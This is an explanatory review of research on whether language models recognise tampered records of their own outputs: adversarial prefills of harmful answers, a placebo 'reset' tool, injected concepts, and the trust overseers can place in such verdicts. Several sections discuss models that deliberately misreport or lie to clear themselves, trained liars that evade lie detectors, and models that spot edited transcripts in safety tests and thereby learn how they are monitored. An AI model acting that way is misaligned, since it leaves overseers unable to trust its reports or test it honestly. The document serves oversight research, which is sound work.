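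The content of a text can override the mark that it is the model's own, especially when the model would normally refuse to write such content. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They inserted the beginning of an answer to a harmful request and let the model continue. They then asked either whether the model had meant what it said, which was Lindsey's question from the "bread" experiment, or whether anyone had tampered with the response.

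The main results cover requests for which the insertion changed a safety classifier's verdict on the answer. Asked the first question, models claimed on average 27.3% of the altered answers as intended. They claimed only 49.3% of their unaltered answers, so they disowned about half of what they had really written. If altered and unaltered answers were equally common, an average claim of intent would raise the probability that an answer was unaltered from 50% to just 64%:

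$$P(\text{unaltered} \mid \text{claimed}) = \frac{0.493}{0.493+0.273} \approx 0.64$$

Results varied widely between models. Qwen3-14B claimed 12.7% of altered answers and about 87% of unaltered ones, so its claims were far more informative than average. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters claimed both kinds of answer at similar rates, or claimed the altered ones more often.

Much of the difference seems to come from the harmful content. When the researchers inserted harmless text unrelated to the request, the Qwen models claimed altered and unaltered answers about equally often, so they had apparently been rejecting harmful text regardless of who wrote it. The two larger Gemma models still distinguished the answers at least as well as before, but they could have done this by noticing that the altered answers began with something irrelevant, as any reader could. The models' explanations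 also tended to refer to the content. Llama models cited their policies in 51% of rejections, and Gemma models cited a failure of their safety protocols in 53%. Qwen models most often said only that they had not intended the answer.

When asked the second question, about tampering, Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B nearly always denied it, whether or not it had happened. Someone who asked only this question would conclude that Qwen3-14B can't tell the difference, although it was the best of the ten models on the question about intent. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did distinguish the two cases, by 24 and 27 percentage points.

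### A tool that reset nothing

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave models a false statement about their own processing, whereas the false records described so far were pieces of text or labels. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, for a new reason each time. With each action, the model described its current state and rated how unpleasant that state was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

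The models could also use a tool that supposedly cleared their internal caches and relieved "processing strain". It did nothing except return the message "Processing state reset complete. System returned to baseline." In a control condition, they had a tool that reported the system's status in neutral language. Each time a model used a tool, Szeider compared the rating it gave then with the rating it gave at its next action. In further runs, the original wording about relief appeared only in the tool's description or only in its message, or the prompt told the model to ignore such wording and judge by progress on the task alone.

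| Average change in rating | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset tool | −0.38 | −1.48 | −1.52 | −1.38 |
| Original description, neutral message | −0.49 | −1.14 | −1.65 | −1.59 |
| Neutral description, original message | 0.00 | −0.90 | −1.61 | −0.63 |
| Status tool | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.30 | −0.57 |
| Reset tool, told to ignore its wording | −0.48 (not significant) | Never used the tool | −2.41 | −1.12 |

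Across all four models, the reset tool lowered the rating by 1.17 points (95% interval 0.95 to 1.39), though no model ever completed the task. The description seems to have mattered more than the message that a reset had happened. The message on its own had no effect on GPT-5.1 and about the same effect on Grok as the status tool.

The instruction to ignore the wording didn't stop the effect in Gemini or Grok. The effect in Gemini is probably smaller than the figure of −2.41, because one run supplied 17 of the 45 observations and showed almost no change. Averaging all the observations equally gives −1.71. Opus never used the tool, so we don't know how its ratings would have changed.

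Szeider offers two readings of the model's reports. They may be unfaithful, meaning that the model's state stayed the same and it wrote what fitted the story. Or the description may have changed the model's processing, and the model reported that change correctly, much as a patient who takes a sugar pill may really feel less pain. The ratings are consistent with both readings. A researcher could look for a change by comparing activations before and after each use of the tool, but would first need a measure of strain that doesn't just respond to words like "baseline".

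On both readings, the ratings are a poor guide to progress on the task. The evidence that the models were wrong about themselves is weaker, because the experiment doesn't establish what the correct ratings were. The models also chose when to use the tool. If they used it when their ratings were unusually high, some of the later fall would have happened anyway. The status tool partly controls for this, but models may have used it when their ratings were closer to normal.

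### Comparison with people

People also accept false records of their choices, an effect called choice blindness. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% including suspicions they mentioned later. Many gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected.

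Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviewed experiments on whether people know the causes of their behaviour. Shoppers who compared articles of clothing in a row chose the one on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left, but denied that position had influenced them. In another experiment, people who took a placebo said to cause palpitations tolerated four times as much electric shock, and only 3 of 12 connected this with the pill. Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders to guess which memorised words had influenced people's later answers. The outsiders' guesses were unrelated to the real influences but agreed closely with the participants' own guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on common theories about behaviour.

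Observer controls in tests of language models follow the same logic, but a model and its observer often tie because the text alone contains enough information for both to answer correctly. The participants and outsiders, by contrast, were equally wrong, which suggests that they shared a mistaken theory.

Participants in Johansson and Hall's choice blindness experiments had seen both faces and made a real choice, so they could check the photograph against their memory. When an experimenter inserts an answer into a transcript, however, the model has often made no choice in that conversation, and the transcript is the main record it has. Accepting the inserted answer is therefore more reasonable than accepting the wrong photograph. Detection rates from the two kinds of experiment aren't comparable, because the participants had no warning of a trick, while the experiments on models usually ask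 directly about tampering or intent.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to choice blindness, because they first established what each model preferred. Johansson and Hall's participants defended the swapped choice, but Claude Opus 4.5 often went back to the option it usually preferred while still claiming the inserted answer as its own.

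## Using a model's verdicts in oversight

A model that readily claims answers it never gave can still help an overseer, as long as the overseer knows how far to trust each verdict. That depends on what else the overseer knows. If $E$ is the evidence already in hand and $v$ is the model's verdict on a record, the odds that the record is false change as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid v,E)}{P(\text{genuine}\mid v,E)} = \frac{P(\text{false}\mid E)}{P(\text{genuine}\mid E)} \times \frac{P(v\mid \text{false},E)}{P(v\mid \text{genuine},E)}$$

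The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the model gives this verdict on false records with how often it does so on genuine ones, among records for which the other evidence looks the same. Even an accurate model can have a ratio of 1. For example, if the model rejects a list because the words don't fit the text, and the overseer has already noticed that, the verdict gives the overseer no new information.

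### What a verdict adds to other evidence

Suppose an audit has produced an autoencoder description of an activation, and the description is several sentences long. The auditor already knows from the log where the description came from, so doesn't need to ask the model about that. The description's accuracy is less certain, and testing every claim by changing the activation takes a lot of work. If the model objects to one claim, such as that it had concluded its user was Irish, the auditor has a reason to test that claim first. The model's general approval of the whole description is much less useful, because most of the description probably restates the text.

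An overseer who wants to know whether someone altered a log usually has better evidence than the model's verdict. A protected copy would settle the question, as would a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The model's verdict matters more when neither exists, for instance when a transcript arrives from another company. Even then, the overseer should also ask other models, because they will also detect an edit that stands out by its style. Altered activations leave no trace in the text, and a hash of the log would not reveal them. A model that could reliably detect them would give the overseer new evidence, but the injection experiments found at best partial detection in models without special training.

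After an incident, the overseer may want to know whether to believe the model's account. Claims about actions, such as which files an agent deleted, are easy to check against the logs, and can help the overseer find entries that a search missed. Claims about motives are harder to check. In a new conversation without the transcript, the model can only guess from its general habits. Its account may also be biased. A model that claims its successes more readily than its failures, as some did in the tests by Wang and colleagues, might sincerely deny taking the action that caused the damage.

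### A calculation for rare forgeries

Most records are presumably genuine, which limits what even a good verdict can show. Suppose 1% of the records an overseer receives are false and the model flags 35% of those, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.5 disowned inserted openings. Suppose also that the overseer tested the model on 100 genuine records and got no false alarms.

That test doesn't prove that the false-alarm rate $F$ is zero. The chance of seeing no false alarm in 100 trials is $(1-F)^{100}$, which is still about 5% when $F$ is 3%. With a rate of 3%, the two possible verdicts would mean:

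$$P(\text{false}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.01\times 0.35}{0.01\times 0.35+0.99\times 0.03}\approx 0.11$$

$$P(\text{false}\mid\text{no flag}) = \frac{0.01\times 0.65}{0.01\times 0.65+0.99\times 0.97}\approx 0.007$$

Out of 10,000 records, 100 would be false. The model would flag 35 of these and miss 65, and it would also flag 297 genuine records. A flagged record could therefore have as little as an 11% chance of being false, while the absence of a flag lowers the chance only from 1% to about 0.7%.

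More genuine controls would make a flag much more informative:

| Genuine records tested, with no false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Lowest plausible chance that a flagged record is false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 11% |
| 650 | 0.46% | 43% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 78% |
| 7,600 | 0.04% | 90% |

The second row roughly matches Opus's position if the researchers tested as many unaltered answers as Opus had stable preferences. Silence is about equally informative in every row, because that depends almost entirely on the share of forgeries the model misses.

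The calculation also assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates will be the same in real use as in the test, which is doubtful. Opus detected 35% of inserted openings, but none when the writer of the insertions imitated five of its genuine answers. Against a forger who did the same, every flag would be a false alarm. The false-alarm rate can change just as much, since Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful software repairs. If a model disowns half of its own work, a flag can't raise the chance of forgery above 2%, even if the model flags every forgery.

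Asking the same model ten times doesn't solve this problem because its answers share the same weaknesses, so ten flags are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be. An 11% chance of tampering is enough to justify spending a few minutes looking for the server's copy of a transcript, but it doesn't justify accusing anyone. An overseer who thought a 1% risk was enough reason to check every record should also keep checking the unflagged ones, since their risk has hardly changed.

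### Models with a reason to misreport

So far, the model's mistakes have been honest. A model with a hidden aim could deliberately accept a false log that clears it, or reject a genuine readout that shows it planning to deceive. Either answer would look like an honest error to the overseer.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model that has learned to call the sky green isn't lying if it now believes the sky is green, or if it has only learned to produce the words. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Earlier successes and failures in detecting lies are therefore hard to interpret.

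They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief while the answer denies it. One model believed that its user was a woman. It chose feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked directly, it claimed not to know the user's gender. The researchers tried four lie detectors on these models and on others that a prompt had told to lie. Three of them had the following balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance):

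| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations during the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the activations while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning as well as the answer, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. This is partly because, when training the liars, the researchers discarded examples in which the reasoning didn't reveal the model's belief. Detection would be much harder with a model that kept its belief out of its reasoning.

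Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for such detectors from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of many auditing tools and only has to be right somewhat more often than chance. Under the strong hope, it could support a confident claim about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Even that wouldn't rule out a goal the model is unaware of. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach. The same two standards apply to a model's own verdicts, but these are harder to rely on because the model chooses what to answer.

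*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a behavioural test can expose a model that falsely claims it can tell two records apart, but not one that falsely claims it can't. A model without the ability will fail a test that requires different answers to the two records, whereas a model with the ability can give exactly the answers of one that lacks it. An overseer can therefore check a model's claim to recognise its own readouts, but can't rely on its claim to find them unfamiliar. The proof covers only behaviour, so evidence from inside the model might still reveal the ability. A model trying to hide the ability might also reveal it by picking the wrong record much more often than chance, which requires some information about which is right.

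As a partial check, an overseer could show the model equal numbers of genuine and false records, with half of each favourable to the model and half unfavourable, and compute the response criterion $c$ separately for favourable and unfavourable records. If the model calls unfavourable records fabricated much more readily, its verdicts depend on their consequences. This wouldn't prove intent, since some models deny writing harmful text whether or not they wrote it. A model that recognised the test could also answer evenly during it, then favour itself when its verdicts had real consequences.

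Better self-knowledge doesn't solve this problem, because a model that can report its misconduct may not do so. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies the willingness to report separately from the ability. Models in the study get tools to open or close channels to human and AI monitors, and each open channel carries the model's structured report of its misbehaviour. Training models to confess has had some success, but the paper notes that confessions also depend on the ability to report internal states, which is still unreliable.

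### When the model recognises the test

A model's ability to recognise altered records would help an overseer check logs, but it can also spoil safety tests that use them. In one common test, developers give a model a transcript in which it appears to have begun sabotaging a project, and see whether it continues. If the model recognises that the earlier turns aren't its own, it may stop for that reason alone. The developers could then overestimate how safe it is, because the test wouldn't show whether it would continue sabotage it had begun itself.

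This concern is realistic because Opus 4.5 disowned about 88% of such transcripts when asked. It also matters for control methods in which developers edit or replace the output of a model they don't trust. A model that notices the edits learns something about how its overseers monitor it. Some introspection experiments have the same weakness, since they also place words in the model's turn.

Developers can't rely on models to report tampering, because models rarely mention it unprompted and may depart from inserted text without saying so. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring separately whether a model flags inserted text and whether it departs from it, and making insertions more realistic in high-stakes tests. Warning models before they start writing increased both detection and departures from the inserted text, but it also made them flag more of their own unaltered text, so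 it doesn't provide a clean measurement.

### Training models to explain themselves

If untrained verdicts are weak, developers can try to train better ones. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used questions whose answers they could work out by experiment. For one task, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and asked whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. For another, they took activations from a sentence about Rome, inserted them while the model processed "Paris is the capital of", and asked how its next word would change. The table shows how often different models predicted the result for Qwen3-8B exactly:

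| Model making the prediction | Inserted activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference, and the model had an advantage over an outsider with the same training data. But that advantage may come more from having similar activations than from being the same model. In a third task, models described what a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B represents. Llama-3.1-8B did better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but its close relative Llama-3-8B did about as well. Under the definition used by Song, Lederman and colleagues, a model does not have privileged access if a relative of the same size performs equally well.

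The same pair of models showed no such advantage when Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained them to predict the effects of editing a prompt. Those questions covered varied behaviour in open-ended answers, whereas a hint question has only a few possible answers. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model trained on one kind of self-explanation will have an advantage on another.

A further difficulty is that training changes the model. Its explanations may then describe the model as it was before, and any later training could make them more outdated. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of explanations of its original behaviour while discouraging the behaviour from changing:

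$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{M}(e\mid q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{M}(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term rewards the model $M$ for giving the correct explanation $e$ to a question $q$ about its behaviour. The second penalises it for answering ordinary inputs $x$ differently from the original model $M_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

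The behaviour still changed somewhat, and unexpectedly the explanations changed with it. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. On the hint task, its explanations of its new behaviour were correct about 88% of the time, compared with 78.5% for a fresh copy trained on that behaviour. This makes it unlikely that the new behaviour was simply easier to predict.

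The researchers also copied activations from one hint question to another, and the effects on the answer and on the explanation were strongly correlated ($r = 0.89$). Without the penalty, the correlation was only 0.53 and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. This suggests that the training led the model to use some of the same computation for acting and explaining.

The effect persisted after some further training. After the model learned arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, it correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect those answers 90.5% of the time, without having been trained to explain them. When the researchers made randomly chosen explanations wrong, the effect appeared if at least 70% of the explanations matched the model's current behaviour, but not if 60% or fewer did. That threshold doesn't always apply, because explanations taken from Llama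 also produced the effect, though they agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases and accuracy fell to 69%.

These results would be useful for monitoring changes during training, but each model was trained and tested on only one kind of question. The method also fails if the behaviour hardly varies, because a model that refuses every harmful request can learn to answer "would not change" every time. Guo and colleagues say it is unknown whether the explanations would stay accurate in a model that had learned to deceive. The questions are also about what the model would do under other conditions. An overseer could use the answers to assess a record that attributes an answer to a hint, but the answers wouldn't show that the model remembers what happened on a particular occasion.

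*Introspection Adapters* (2026) takes an approach closer to an audit. It describes a small add-on, trained on eight categories of models with known behaviours, that makes a model report what it learned in fine-tuning. With an extra step that summarises the reports, the method detected models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests written in code. An auditor can then test for the behaviour a report describes.

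### Detection training that did not transfer

One way to try to improve a model's verdicts on records is to train it to detect interference. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained Gemma 3 27B to report whether they had injected a concept, using 300 nouns, and tested it on 50 others. They injected the concept only while the model read the prompt, so the injection could not directly steer the words of the answer. The trained model detected every injection and raised no false alarms. The untrained model reported an injection in 37% of runs with one and 75% of runs without one.

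But the trained model had learned little about what was injected. When asked to name the concept or report that there was none, it was right 26.6% of the time, compared with 25.9% for the untrained model. Most of its correct answers came from runs with no injection, and it named only 2.6% of the injected concepts.

Training on naming raised that figure to 84.6%, but this skill seemed narrow too. When the researchers injected "popes" and asked, without naming the concept, whether it was living or non-living, the model answered "Popes". It also said that spears and concrete were living. These were small informal tests, so they don't rule out some ability to reason about injected concepts. Neither kind of training significantly improved the model's control over how strongly it represented a concept while copying a sentence.

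So even if a model detected tampering perfectly, an auditor would learn very little from that about whether the same model could find the false word in an edited J-lens list. The auditor would have to test that separately.

### Telling grounded reports from ungrounded ones

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* studies the harder case in which nobody can check whether a report is true. Versions of Qwen3-32B learned to choose products, such as washing machines, for fictitious characters. Each character had random hidden weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, so the models couldn't guess them from common sense. The researchers inferred the weights from each model's choices and asked the model to state them in separate conversations.

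The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended weights, but its stated weights correlated only 0.25 with its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe its choices. The smaller 4B and 8B versions also learned to choose well, but they never learned to describe their choices accurately, and their stated weights tended to be the opposite of those they used.

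*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* used 32 pairs of models for its blinded test. Both models in a pair learned the same character's preferences and chose equally well, but only one could describe those preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference.

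The two groups' scores overlap too much for one model's score to establish whether it is accurate. The standard deviation was 0.26 among the accurate models and 0.10 among the others. If scores in both groups follow bell curves, an accurate model would outscore an inaccurate one about 82% of the time, and about one in six accurate models would score below the inaccurate group's average. A high score is therefore better evidence of accuracy than a low score is of inaccuracy. An accurate model with a low score might also have reached the right answer without using the preferences behind its choices.

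Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers built all the accurate models on the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier stage, so the scores may partly reflect other differences between the stages. A second experiment gives their interpretation some support. They switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and tested the models on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer of these weights to recover the same share of their behaviour. Nobody has yet tried this kind of comparison on verdicts about readouts or logs.

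### How much weight a verdict deserves

Self-reports give overseers limited but real information, so there is a case for giving them some weight. They are easy to collect and can mention things an auditor hadn't thought to look for, whereas a probe detects only what someone trained it to detect. Some models trained to explain themselves have done so better than an outside model, and some models without such training gave very few false alarms in the tests that measured them.

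The case for using a model's verdicts only to generate hypotheses is that all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, where an overseer needs the verdicts least. Accuracy on those questions may not carry over to ones nobody can check, especially if the model has a reason to mislead. Even Li, Guo and colleagues, who are optimistic about training, say that in high-stakes settings such explanations must always be validated with more rigorous methods.

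The disagreement is mostly about how far a model's measured accuracy generalises. The nonsense-question result suggests that it can generalise to new behaviour of the same form. But detection training didn't help with naming, and lie detectors that worked on prompted lies largely failed on trained ones. The current evidence favours treating most verdicts as leads to investigate. An overseer can rely more on a narrow kind of verdict after measuring its error rates on similar records, but even that verdict shouldn't count for much if the model could gain by misreporting.

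People on either side could accept the following rules:

- Measure hits and false alarms on the same kind of record, with the same wording, and use the highest plausible false-alarm rate in calculations. Repeat the measurement when the model changes.
- Give the same material to the best available observer, and credit the model only with what it adds.
- Where possible, change the internal state while keeping the text fixed, and check that the verdict changes in the predicted direction.
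- Let a flag start an investigation or move a record up the queue, but don't let an acceptance or a denial end one.
- Look for independent confirmation before acting on a verdict that benefits the model, and compare its verdicts on convenient and inconvenient records.
- Decide before asking what each possible verdict will lead to, so that nobody can dismiss an unwelcome answer as confabulation and keep a welcome one as evidence.
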